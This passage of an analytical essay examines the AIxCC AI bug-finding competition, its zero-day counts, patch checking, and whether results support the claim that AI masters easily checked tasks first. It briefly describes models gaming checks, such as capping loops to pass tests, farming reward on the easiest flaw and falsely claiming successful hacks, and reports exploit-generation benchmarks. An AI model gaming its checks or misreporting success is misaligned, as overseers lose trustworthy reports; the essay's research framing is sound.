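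The flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev all appeared in the third phase or later, and a plain fuzzer could find most of them. A system that had stopped by then lost points on some of the easiest flaws in the competition. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead in the last five, where many of its rivals did worse than expected from the results of the laboratory fuzzer and repair agents.

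Team Atlanta made robustness its first priority. Different groups had built its CRS's three bug-finding systems on different principles, and the systems shared as little as possible so that one could fail without stopping the others. One part of the CRS still failed and produced nothing on the POI challenges, which held seven of the 23 planted Java flaws. The only sign of activity was the regular signal that the system was still running. Shellphish also reported several technical problems, including a wrong setting for its language-model budget, and spent $2,900 of the available $50,000.

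Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran only the plain fuzzer and a basic repair agent, but ran them reliably on every challenge, would have finished in the top three. Nobody has built such a system and entered it in a competition, and most of the finalists were not reliable under competition conditions. Still, the estimate gives reason to doubt that the ranking reflects skill at finding and repairing flaws. A high score is good evidence that a design worked, but a low score could reflect weak methods, a full disk or a cautious strategy, and the logs that the teams sent to the organizers are too incomplete to tell which.

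The same problem affects the relation between score and spending on language models. The ranking by spending is almost identical to the ranking by score; only Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain change places. Reliability alone could produce much of that pattern, because a system that crashes on the second day stops both spending money and scoring points. The similar rankings therefore don't establish that more use of AI produced better results.

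## The real zero-days and what a crash says about them

CRSs might find planted flaws partly because the planted code looks out of place, like a handler for an invented protocol in a mature networking tool. That can't explain how they found the zero-days, which nobody planted. DARPA and Zhang and colleagues both report that every finalist found at least one zero-day. The total number is less clear, as is the number that matter for security.

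### Eighteen, 25 or 27 flaws

The first real flaw came from the semifinal. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how its CRS found and patched a bug in the SQLite3 database engine, which the team had not known would be one of the projects. The team reported the bug through SQLite's usual process. SQLite's developers had fixed it in their main development version by 16 August 2024, according to a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024).

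For the final, DARPA announced 18 real flaws and 11 patches. Carney's slides show that all 11 patches were for Java software and that three came from a CRS that had no PoV for the flaw. DARPA did not explain why no flaw in C had a patch. Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of which were patched.

Helen Woeste gives a third figure in *Hack to the Future* (2026), an account of what happened after the competition. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which the Open Source Security Foundation brought in to handle the real flaws. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce each flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers, and the firm confirmed 27 issues.

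| Source | C | Java | Total | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 12 |
| Woeste, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 27 | Not given |

None of these sources explains the differences. DARPA's count was early, and Carney promised in the slides to provide more information once disclosure was complete. Later analysis may have split some groups of crashes into separate flaws. For example, six of the 25 are stack overflows in PDFBox, and the organizers had no patches of their own to help tell them apart.

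DARPA's correction to its count of planted flaws doesn't explain the difference between 18 and 25. The correction lowered that count by seven, which matches the difference. But if the organizers had moved seven discovered flaws from one list to the other, the number of planted flaws found would also have fallen, and it stayed at 54.

The distinction between planted and real flaws was not always clear. Some of the few real flaws among the 63 came from crashes that OSS-Fuzz had recorded but nobody had reported. Lacrosse's results are also hard to reconcile. Its CRS had only one accepted PoV, apparently for a planted flaw, yet Zhang and colleagues include Lacrosse among the teams that found a zero-day.

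Maintainers discovered and patched one of DARPA's 18 zero-days, a flaw in C code, in parallel with the competition. It was probably in systemd, because Carney's slides label one of the six C flaws "1 replay - SystemD". The maintainers' fix is independent evidence that the flaw was worth repairing, but it also means they would have removed it without the competition.

### Where the systems found them

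Zhang and colleagues write that eight challenges had no planted flaw, but their detailed list shows 12 (seven full scans and five delta scans). Only two of the 25 zero-days came from these challenges, one in healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts medical data between formats, and one in the monitoring system HertzBeat.

The other 23 came from challenges that also had planted flaws, and PDFBox and POI alone account for 13. The competition therefore offers few examples of a CRS finding a flaw in code where the organizers hadn't planted any. The lack of results elsewhere doesn't show that the remaining code was sound, since nobody knows what flaws it contained.

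Six of the zero-days, three in curl and three in PDFBox, came from delta-scan challenges, where a crash counted only if it had been impossible before the code change. Both changes were small, at 657 and 455 lines, and both contained planted flaws. If the organizers applied their rule strictly, the changes must have introduced or exposed all six zero-days. Some could then be accidental mistakes in the organizers' own additions, which the public versions of curl and PDFBox would not contain. Woeste names curl among the affected projects, so at least one of the three curl flaws was probably in the real software.

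Even with these doubts, the zero-days are good evidence that the systems did more than recognize planted code. They are weaker evidence that finding them required AI, because Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer experiment covered only the planted flaws, and we don't know what share of the zero-days conventional tools would have found.

### What kinds of crash they were

Zhang and colleagues listed the project and crash type for each zero-day but withheld further details because maintainers had not yet fixed all of the bugs.

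| Type of crash | Language | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | Java | 8 | PDFBox (6), POI, healthcare-data-harmonization |
| Out of memory | Java | 6 | POI (3), PDFBox (2), HertzBeat |
| Class not found | Java | 1 | PDFBox |
| Signed integer overflow | C | 4 | shadowsocks-libev (3), Little CMS |
| Buffer overflow | C | 2 | curl, Wireshark |
| Abort | C | 2 | curl, systemd |
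| Segmentation fault | C | 1 | curl |
| Memory leak | C | 1 | Mongoose |

The two buffer overflows are the type of bug that most often threatens security. The published descriptions don't state whether the programs read or write outside the buffer, though writing is usually more dangerous.

A segmentation fault occurs when the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to access. The cause can be serious memory corruption or something much milder, such as a null pointer dereference, in which the program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to valid memory.

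The eight Java stack overflows are a different kind of bug from the stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, despite the similar name. They happen when so many unfinished function calls pile up that the program runs out of room to track them. Java then raises an error instead of letting the program overwrite other data. The out-of-memory crashes have a similar effect. Together these two types make up 14 of the 25 zero-days, and their main danger is denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program unavailable.

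How much a crash matters depends on how the program is deployed. Suppose a hospital uses PDFBox to extract text from referral letters. If each letter has its own process, a malicious file stops one process and the staff lose one letter. If a single process handles all letters and nothing restarts it, the same crash could stop the whole service.

The remaining types are harder to judge. A signed integer overflow can be dangerous or harmless, depending on what the program does with the wrong number. An abort usually means the program detected a condition that should never occur and deliberately stopped, which is safer than continuing but still interrupts the service. The memory leak is in Mongoose, a networking library, so it could matter for servers that run for weeks. The missing class in PDFBox could be an ordinary packaging mistake, perhaps in the test build.

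Only three of the 25, the two buffer overflows and the segmentation fault, clearly involve invalid memory access. The scoring rules treated all 25 alike, so a PoV for a missing class in PDFBox was worth as much as one for a buffer overflow in Wireshark.

Team Atlanta's semifinal bug in SQLite3 was a null pointer dereference, according to Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding zero-days. The bug inspired Google to try its own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite, and the agent found a stack buffer underflow, an access before the start of a buffer. Google judged that flaw exploitable and believed it was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Google did not describe Team Atlanta's earlier find that way, although the competition's rules would have treated both as crashes.

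### Bugs and vulnerabilities

One argument for counting crashes without sorting them is that it takes time and skill to find out whether an attacker can exploit a bug, and the first assessment can be wrong. Carney's slides adapt a remark by the magician Teller to describe a vulnerability as "someone spending more time on [a bug] than anyone else might reasonably expect". A maintainer who fixes every crash doesn't have to predict which ones a determined attacker could exploit.

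But maintainers have limited time. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) warns that AI has sharply increased the number of reports about low-impact flaws, each of which may take hours or days to evaluate. Some of these flaws are not vulnerabilities under the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to prevent. For example, if only an administrator who already controls the machine can use a program, letting that administrator do something privileged is not a vulnerability.

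This affected the competition's zero-days directly. POI's threat model, which Woeste quotes, tells users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", an exception being Java's usual way of reporting that something has gone wrong. Anyone who builds a service on POI therefore has to plan for such failures. Woeste concludes that findings based on exceptions are not security issues for that project. All four of POI's zero-days are stack overflows or out-of-memory crashes, so they probably fall into this group. (Strictly, Java classes both as errors rather than exceptions, and Woeste does not discuss whether POI's maintainers make that distinction.)

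The same reasoning may apply to some planted flaws. At least one in POI makes the program reserve too much memory, so a CRS could earn points for proving a flaw that the project's maintainers might not accept as a vulnerability.

Woeste suggests that a CRS should check its findings against a project's documentation before reporting them. The final did not test this, which is harder than producing a crash because threat models are written in ordinary language and often leave some cases undecided.

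### Why the patch check was weaker

The organizers had no PoVs of their own for the zero-days, so the replay tested a patch only against the competitors' inputs.

This could still be a reasonable test if several teams found the same flaw. FuzzingBrain's own summary of the final lists six zero-days, four of which other teams also found. Only FuzzingBrain found the other two, one in C and one in Java, so any patch it wrote for them would have faced only its own PoVs.

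The three patches from a CRS without a PoV had a more independent test, because the organizers must have checked them against other systems' inputs, which the CRS that wrote the patch had never seen.

The functional tests were probably weaker for the real zero-days too. The organizers didn't know about these flaws, so they couldn't write tests in advance for the behaviour that a careless repair might break, as they could for the flaws they planted.

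The common types of zero-day make this a practical concern. An obvious way to prevent a stack overflow is to limit how deeply a document's elements can be nested. Suppose a patch sets the limit at 100 levels. It stops the crash from every PoV, and it passes the project's tests because no test document has more than 20 levels. A user with a legitimate 120-level document can no longer open it. A limit may well be the right repair, but someone who knows how people use the software has to choose it.

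Zhang and colleagues' manual review covered only patches for planted flaws. Nobody seems to have published a similar review of the 12 zero-day patches, so it isn't known how many are correct.

### What happened after the competition

Woeste gives the fullest account of the disclosures. Some of the 27 issues fell outside the project's threat model. Maintainers had already fixed others by the time Ada Logics tried to reproduce them. One was not strictly a zero-day, because OSS-Fuzz had found it before the competition, though the project had not fixed it.

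According to Woeste, the early fixes happened because the AIxCC teams had probably sent their harnesses to the projects before Ada Logics finished its checks, and testing with those harnesses found the same bugs again. If so, a good harness and ordinary fuzzing were enough to find some of the zero-days. The competition helped by supplying the harnesses, but these cases provide little evidence of what language models added.

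Woeste names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. They account for only ten of the 25 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list. PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark are missing from Woeste's list, although Woeste discusses POI elsewhere. The list may include only projects where an issue remained after the checks, but Woeste doesn't explain the selection.

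In several cases, OSTIF's partners sent a patch written by a CRS along with the report. Woeste doesn't say how many patches maintainers accepted. DARPA, Woeste, and Zhang and colleagues give no CVE number (an identifier in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for any zero-day from the final. Some of the zero-days may have one, and a flaw without one isn't necessarily harmless. But the public record doesn't show how many of the 25 the maintainers considered vulnerabilities, or how many of the 12 patches they use.

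### What the released systems found later

The finalists kept working on their systems, partly because DARPA offered another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By the program's end in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, but $10,000 was the most a team could earn per project. The figures would fit if 83 were the number of awards, with several teams working on some of the same projects.

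Three teams have also published or supplied totals of their own, which Woeste reports.

| Team | Flaws found | Where | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 62 | 26 projects, including Ghidra and the printing system CUPS | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 projects, including PHP and memcached | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in or around the Linux kernel, 10 in other software | Not given |

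These totals probably overlap with DARPA's 83, and two of the teams reported flaws in OpenLDAP, so adding the figures could count some flaws twice. The third column is more useful than the totals. Maintainers had confirmed or fixed a little over two-thirds of the findings from each of the first two teams, and some of the rest may be awaiting an answer. Confirmation is a different check from a crash, because a maintainer can decide that a reproducible crash doesn't matter.

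Theori's system, now a commercial product called Xint, found a flaw (CVE-2026-31789) in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet's secure traffic. According to Xint, the flaw is a heap buffer overflow that could cause a crash or possibly let an attacker run code, which makes it potentially more serious than most of the final's zero-days. OpenSSL was also one of the final's projects, but none of the seven systems found a zero-day there. This flaw may not have been in the 2025 version or within reach of a harness, so it is unclear whether they missed it.

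Theori found the flaw by scanning more than 600,000 lines of code, which produced 411 possible vulnerabilities. The team examined the 17 ranked most severe, demonstrated 14 of them in under an hour and dismissed the other three as false positives. It then submitted only one, so that OpenSSL's maintainers could concentrate on a threat that mattered. In AIxCC, a CRS that held back 13 valid PoVs would have given up points.

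The later discoveries don't show what the 2025 systems could have done alone, because the teams chose the targets, communicated with maintainers and could use newer language models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams also had to change their systems to find real flaws instead of synthetic ones, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports people could read. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices, whose software is often available only as machine code.

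Cybersecurity Dive also reports that AI has been particularly useful for logic bugs, which conventional tools would not flag as defects, but it gives no figures. The final's 25 zero-days can't provide any, because each of these unplanted flaws, like the planted ones, had to produce a crash through a harness to count.

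## Whether the results can confirm the verifiability thesis

AIxCC is an awkward test of the verifiability thesis because the thesis compares tasks whose answers are easy to check with tasks whose answers are not, and the competition counted only crashes as discoveries. How much the results can show depends on the version of the thesis.

### Four versions of the thesis

| Version | Result that would have counted against it | Could AIxCC have produced that result? |
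|---|---|---|
| Capability claim: AI can do some checkable security tasks | The finalists achieve nothing beyond what older tools can do | Yes |
| Search claim: a check helps a system search while it works on a problem | A system does just as well when it can't test its own attempts | Only if somebody had run the same system with and without its tests |
| Training claim: a task is easier to train AI on if its answers are easy to check | Models learn poorly checked tasks as easily as well-checked ones | No, because most teams trained no models |
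| Order claim: AI masters more checkable tasks before less checkable ones | Systems find broken access rules as reliably as buffer overflows | Hardly, because nearly all scored work had an automatic check |

The competition supports the capability claim. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that a plain fuzzer had missed in the laboratory, probably because they used language models. But a person could accept this and still believe that AI is equally good at work that nobody can check.

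The search claim concerns a trained system that tries something, runs a check and uses the result to decide what to try next. Fuzzing depends on this entirely, since a fuzzer that couldn't detect crashes would generate millions of inputs with no way to tell which mattered. Programmers knew that long before AIxCC. It is less certain how much a check helps a language model that can read the code first. According to O2Lab's slides, models can often write complex working code in one or two attempts, and a system that good has less use for a hundred retries. Measuring the effect would require running the same CRS with and without its own crash and patch tests.

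Wei makes the training claim, which is easy to confuse with the search claim. Yegon Kim's essay *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes the two by when an answer can be checked. Some coding tasks come with tests, so a system can check its answer to the problem someone wants solved. In competition mathematics, a company can train a model on thousands of old problems because it has the answer key, but the key doesn't help with a new problem, and without a key, checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it.

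A check that is useful for search can still be bad for training. AIxCC's patch tests were useful for discarding bad patches, but a model trained to pass them might learn to cap loops instead of repairing them. An answer key, by contrast, is excellent for training but unavailable when the model is given a new problem.

Wei's essay moves between the two claims. Verifier's law is about training, but Wei says that perhaps the greatest public use of easy verification is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. AlphaEvolve can keep raising its score on such a problem without its language model having to learn anything. Kim argues that training is also a search, for a model that passes the check on many practice problems. If so, evidence for the search claim gives the training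 claim some indirect support.

The order claim is the verifiability thesis itself. It could be true even if the training claim were false, for example because AI companies spend more money on tasks they can score. The order claim will also have exceptions, because a task can be easy to check but very hard to do. The curl flaw behind AES encryption had as clear a check as any other, but none of the seven systems triggered it.

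Misses like that are weak evidence against Wei's law, because Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years", not immediately. The crash check also lacks one of the five, since it only gives a pass or a fail.

### What the scoreboard could not show

Testing the order claim requires results on both tasks that a machine can mark and tasks that it can't. A CRS that finds only buffer overflows would get the same discovery score as one that finds the same overflows and can also detect when a hospital system lets any nurse open any patient's record. The headline result of 54 flaws out of 63 would therefore have been the same however good or bad AI was at work that no machine can mark.

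Language models had already shown some ability of this kind. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes how OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. One connection could free an object while another was still using it, and finding the flaw required reasoning about how several connections might share the same data. In AIxCC, such a find would have earned no discovery points without an input that caused a crash.

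Another group deliberately chose a human oracle. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* explains that its team knew of no reliable security benchmark at the level it wanted, so the team tested its system on live software. A finding counted as a success when the project's maintainers accepted that it deserved a CVE number. Maintainers are strict and slow judges, and no system can consult them a thousand times a day. The team's system may well have used automatic checks along the way, but the final test was the maintainers' acceptance, which AIxCC had no means of scoring.

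DARPA left out such judgements deliberately. Under its guide to the final, a team could earn recognition but no points for abilities that were too subjective to score. A CRS could submit its own structured report to show that it understood a flaw, but the report did not affect its score. It also had to justify labelling a SARIF alert correct or incorrect, but only the label was scored. The 2023 draft listed six areas in which a CRS should excel, including writing patches that human maintainers would probably accept. The final's list of eight areas does not include maintainers' acceptance.

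DARPA planned to publish the teams' work on challenges without harnesses in the competition's archive, so success outside the scored tasks might still have been recorded. But it offered no points and no separate budget for this work, and a team competing for $4 million had little reason to build anything for it. The absence of such work from the archive would therefore not show that the systems were incapable of it.

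The choice of software narrowed the range further. As lkmidas points out, the final included only C and Java projects compatible with OSS-Fuzz. A project could therefore take part only if tools for crash-testing it existed or somebody could build them.

### The same gap in Wei's benchmarks

Wei's benchmark evidence for verifier's law has a similar gap. Hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the solved ones would be mostly easy to check even if checkability had no effect on whether AI could solve them.

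Suppose researchers propose 100 easy-to-check benchmarks and 100 hard-to-check ones, and AI becomes able to solve 80 per cent of each group.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Become popular | 90 | 10 |
| Popular and solved | 72 | 8 |

In this example, AI solves 80 per cent of the popular benchmarks that are easy to check (72 out of 90) and 80 per cent of those that are hard to check (8 out of 10). Easy-to-check benchmarks make up 90 per cent of the ones it solved only because they make up 90 per cent of the popular ones. Testing whether checkability matters therefore requires comparing the success rates of the two groups. The second rate rests on only ten cases, and in practice someone would also have to find a trustworthy way of marking them.

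AIxCC resembles a single entry in the left-hand column. A prize competition must produce a defensible ranking and a benchmark must produce a score, so both tend to use tasks that a machine can grade.

Wei's main argument, apart from the benchmarks, is about how neural networks learn. A fast, reliable check lets a company make many small adjustments to a model, each based on a clear signal of what worked. That argument may well be right, but the list of benchmarks gives it little support.

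### How far a success should move an opinion

Bayes's rule is a standard way to calculate how much a result should change confidence in a claim. The numbers here are again invented.

Suppose someone gives the order claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, they would have expected the finalists to succeed with probability 0.8. The rival explanation is that language models have become better at programming in general, regardless of how easy the work is to check. If that is the full explanation, this person would have expected success with probability 0.7.

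| | Order claim | General growth in coding skill |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The two multiplied | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Confidence after a success | 0.40 / 0.75 = 53% | 0.35 / 0.75 = 47% |

The success raises confidence in the order claim only from 50 to 53 per cent, because both explanations made success likely. A failure would have lowered confidence to 40 per cent, because failure had a probability of 0.2 under the order claim and 0.3 under the other explanation.

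The results could have been much more informative if the same systems had also attempted equally difficult security work that was hard to check, and had done badly at it. If that combination of success and failure has a probability of 0.6 under the order claim and 0.2 under general growth, confidence in the order claim rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

The 0.7 is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thought in 2023 that general progress would probably not be enough might put it at 0.4, and the actual result would then raise their confidence to 67 per cent. But O2Lab's experience is a good reason to take general progress seriously. Its researchers said that one of their biggest surprises was how fast language models had improved, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries. By then, AI was writing more than 90 per cent of the code for their CRS.

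However, Wei's thesis may itself partly explain the growth in coding skill, because programs are easy to run and test. A fairer rival explanation is that AI is improving at the same rate in checkable and uncheckable work. AIxCC can't rule that out either, because it measured almost no uncheckable work.

It would also be wrong to treat each planted flaw as a separate test, because the 63 results are not independent. They came from the same seven systems, which used many of the same language models under the same rules. If general growth explains one success, it probably explains many of the others. With the original figures, 54 successes and nine failures would raise confidence to about 97 per cent only if the results were independent.

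### Who made the tasks checkable

Whether the results of a search for software flaws can be checked depends on what tools someone has prepared. In AIxCC, the organizers prepared nearly all of them.

DARPA's first sample problem was a kernel flaw, published in its 2023 draft with the faulty code and a patch. The draft did not include a harness, a test suite or the means to build the software, as Trail of Bits complained the following month. A competitor could study the flaw but had no ready-made way to check an answer. Supplying those tools makes answers easy to check without changing the flaw.

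According to Zhang and colleagues, one scored challenge in the final used OpenSSL and had 30 harnesses, while one of the five unscored challenges also used OpenSSL but had no harnesses.

DARPA's *Littoral Bonsai*, the official page for the systemd challenge, shows some of the work involved in planting flaws. For each flaw, the organizers recorded an author, a harness and a type of weakness, and explained why the code was vulnerable and what made the flaw interesting. One author, nemo, wrote a flaw in the code that reads rules for hardware devices, "inspired by how buggy string parsing in C is". Somebody also had to make sure that an input could reach the flaw and that the software still worked.

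In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk at an engineering conference, David Brumley (2026) says that DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge cost $60 million to design, yet half of its hand-made challenges turned out to contain flaws that the designers hadn't known about. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a senior executive at the security company Bugcrowd. His team won that contest, and by his own account he designed AIxCC's scoring algorithm. He sees the shortage of security experts as a continuing constraint on AI companies that want to train models on security tasks, because somebody has to build the oracles.

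This is consistent with Wei's essay, which recommends this kind of preparation. But it limits how far the results apply to security work in general, because they show what AI systems can do once experts have supplied harnesses, build tools and tests. A maintainer whose project has no harness must first get one, and any estimate of how much work the AI has saved should include the time that takes.

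The reasoning can also become circular. If people can make almost any task more checkable with enough effort, then whenever AI masters a task, someone can point to the tests that helped and call the task checkable. The order claim is a real prediction only if someone rates how checkable each task is before seeing the results, and states whether the rating applies before or after people have worked to make the task more checkable.

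AI systems now do part of the preparation. FuzzingBrain, which continued after the competition, uses AI to help write harnesses for the projects it examines. One of these is Apache Avro, a Java and C library for storing data, where FuzzingBrain found three flaws that the maintainers have fixed. Kim also expects AI systems to benefit from inventing their own checks as they work, especially for the smaller steps of a larger problem.

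If this works well, the line between checkable and uncheckable tasks will move, perhaps quickly. But writing a harness is itself a task that is harder to check. The harness has to use the software as real programs do, or it may cause the crashes itself. A sanitizer can't determine whether it did, so a person may have to, or the system may have to compare the harness with how other software calls the same functions.

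### Who trained the models

To test the training claim well, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on security tasks with a reliable automatic check and the other on similar tasks with a slower or less reliable check. They would spend the same amount on each copy, then compare how much each had learned.

AIxCC had nothing like this. Most teams used commercial models as they were and worked on the prompts, tools and surrounding software. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams trained open models further but that only one, Team Atlanta, used the result in the final. Its winning system used a small version of Meta's Llama to pick out the code that a repair agent needed to see. Trail of Bits describes the model as specialized in analysing C code. The competition's results can't show how much the model contributed, because the system combined it with many other components.

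Zhang and colleagues explain that teams had practical reasons to avoid training models: it was uncertain and costly, suitable data were hard to get, and prompting the best commercial models was more predictable. They suggest that a future competition could have a separate track for open models.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have trained their commercial models partly on automatically checked programming tasks. If so, the finalists benefited from the process that Wei describes. But the organizers' data cover only what the models did during the competition, not how the companies had trained them. The competition could at most have shown that the finished models were good at these tasks, which is compatible with the training claim and with several alternatives.

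### A prediction that could have failed

Defenders of the thesis can reply that the systems could have done badly, since an automatic check does not guarantee success. In the semifinal, all the systems together found only 22 of the 59 planted flaws, according to DARPA. For the final, DARPA's *Arch Assembly Full*, the official page for the full scan of POI, lists 17 harnesses and five flaws, one of them a real bug that was already in the code. Five teams scored with PoVs in that scan, but none scored with a patch.

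This is a good defence of the capability claim, because in 2023 nobody knew whether autonomous systems could find and repair flaws in large open-source projects, and the competition could have shown that they couldn't. It is a weaker defence of the order claim, because the explanation based on general growth in coding skill could have failed the same test and also passed it. That is why the probability in the Bayesian example changed so little.

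The systems' success also doesn't provide much support for the thesis, because if they had failed, its defenders could have blamed engineering, often with good reason. The line of code that Team Atlanta caught a few hours before the deadline could have ruined the winning entry, and that failure would not have been evidence about whether AI masters checkable tasks first. Several other finalists did lose points to full disks and similar faults.

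A better reply is that checkability varied somewhat within AIxCC. A CRS could run the whole check on a PoV before submitting it, but only part of the check on a patch, and it had no official check to run on its judgement of a SARIF alert. Even the crash check was imperfect, since some of the real flaws that Woeste describes were not security problems under the projects' own threat models.

This weakens the objection that there was no contrast but doesn't remove it. Writing an input that crashes a program is a different job from repairing the program, so if systems do better at one, the cause could be the quality of the check, the difficulty of the job or how much effort the teams put into it. The organizers also chose some flaws to be easy to find, so a simple comparison of totals would partly reflect that choice.

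### Why practitioners expect checks to matter

The strongest support for the search and training claims comes from people who build such systems and can explain how a check helps them.

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment in which two language models wrote programs, called exploits, to take advantage of a previously unknown security flaw in a small piece of software. An automatic test checked whether each exploit worked. One model succeeded in every scenario and the other in most.

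Heelan expects some security tasks to become "industrialised", meaning that an organization's output will depend on how much computing it can buy rather than how many experts it employs. For this to happen, the AI must be able to search for a solution by itself, with suitable tools and enough ability to make sensible choices, and it must have a fast and accurate way to verify its solution without a human. An organization can then spend more on computing to try more possibilities and keep the ones that work. In Heelan's harder scenarios, the models kept finding solutions as spending rose, until the budget ran out.

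This is a clear mechanism for the search claim, and AIxCC met both requirements. Heelan adds a further condition, which has little to do with checking, that search is much easier if the AI can do it offline, where a failed attempt has no consequences. When an intruder is moving through a company's network, one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan compares this to the work of engineers who keep large online services running, where an AI that accidentally deletes the live database can't go back and try something else.

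Wei's five properties all describe the check, and none covers whether failed attempts do harm. An engineer may find out within seconds that a change has broken a website, but a fast and accurate check doesn't make it acceptable to try a thousand changes. In AIxCC, a CRS could crash its own copy of the software as often as it liked. Some of the success that people attribute to checkability may therefore have come from failures being harmless, and the results can't separate the two effects because nearly every task had both properties.

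Heelan's argument leads to the prediction that tasks AI can practise offline should become industrialised before tasks that require care in a live system. However, Heelan considers the experiment less informative about live tasks, and thinks it would be strange if AI could automate software engineering but never manage live tasks. One sign that it can manage them would be companies successfully selling AI that fully replaces the engineers who run online services.

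Brumley argues that security suits reinforcement learning because many of its steps have a visible result that an oracle can confirm, such as a crash or control over the program. He reports that language models readily produce false claims of successful hacks, so using another model to check them is a poor substitute for running the attack. He also reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, which is evidence that AI companies value checkable security tasks. This doesn't show how much their models learn from those tasks, and Brumley has a commercial interest in the method.

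Brumley also explains how training can go wrong even with a reliable check. If a program has several flaws and every crash earns the same reward, a model can repeatedly collect the reward for the easiest flaw and never learn to find the others. Telling the model which flaw to look for prevents this but gives away much of the answer. Brumley's solution is to ask for all the flaws in a program, reward the model for the share it finds, and penalize submissions that trigger nothing. AIxCC similarly gave one score per flaw and applied an accuracy multiplier. For Brumley, then, the designer of a check also has to decide what counts as a new discovery.

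Brumley's results on a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, show that a forecast based on checkability alone would have missed a large difference in difficulty between two tasks. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets with each, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. Automatic tests can confirm success at both of these tasks. Google's Gemini and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, triggered about half of the flaws but never gained full control. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 and gained full control with 30.

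Heelan asks AI companies and government institutes to test models on real, well-defended software and to publish how much computing they used and how many working exploits the models produced, even if there were none. Publishing failures would reduce the selection problem that affects both AIxCC and Wei's benchmarks. But testing the order claim would also require attempts at tasks that can't be graded automatically.

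## Comparisons between more and less checkable tasks inside the competition

The organizers could check the answers to every scored task in AIxCC, but the tasks differed in how much of that check a CRS could run itself before submitting. This difference allows some rough comparisons between more and less checkable tasks.

### Rating the tasks by Wei's properties

Wei does not apply the five properties to AIxCC, so the ratings below are judgements. The first five rows rate the organizers' check, which decided the score. The last two rows show who could run each part of that check.

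| | Finding a crash | Patching with a PoV | Patching without a PoV | Judging a SARIF report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Fast to verify | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Scalable to verify | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Low noise | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Continuous reward | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| What the CRS could check | Whether the input causes a crash | Whether the patch builds, stops the CRS's own PoVs and passes any available tests | Whether the patch builds and passes any available tests | Nothing directly, though a matching crash supports a report |
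| What only the organizers could check | Which PoVs share a flaw | Other teams' PoVs and hidden tests | All PoVs and hidden tests | Whether the report is right |

Patches are harder to check partly because people can disagree about what a good patch is. DARPA's page for the systemd challenge describes one planted flaw as tricky to patch "correctly", with only one right solution, but the automatic check would have accepted any patch that stopped the crashes and passed the tests. That check is also noisy, since reviewers rejected more than a third of the passing results they examined.

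Checking a patch can also be slow. Wei asks for a check that takes a few seconds, but every patch requires a new build. Zhang and colleagues measured build times from 16 seconds for a Mongoose challenge to more than eight minutes for Wireshark, on a machine with 128 processor cores. The slow build probably prevented Team Atlanta from patching one Wireshark flaw in the final. One of its agents could patch the flaw in the laboratory, but in the final the CRS allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and the build took most of that time. This is a single case, but the agent and the flaw were the same in both settings, so the difficulty of the flaw can't explain the difference.

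The two patching tasks have identical ratings because the organizers ran the same tests on both. Judging a SARIF report rates as highly as finding a crash because the organizers knew the answers in advance. With enough such reports and their answers, a company could train a model on this task too. These tasks differ only in the last two rows, and Wei's list of properties doesn't include who has the check. The comparisons therefore bear mostly on the search claim, that a check helps a system while it works on a problem, and much less on the training and order claims.

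### Thirteen SARIF reports

Each SARIF report in the final described a possible flaw at a particular place in the code. A CRS had to label the report correct or incorrect, considering only that flaw at that place. If a report claimed a buffer overflow in a function that had none, the right answer was "incorrect", even if the same project had a real flaw elsewhere.

The organizers sent 13 reports, eight valid and five invalid, without PoVs. The valid reports described flaws on the organizers' own list. According to DARPA, one of these was a path traversal flaw in POI that an organizer had found in the existing code.

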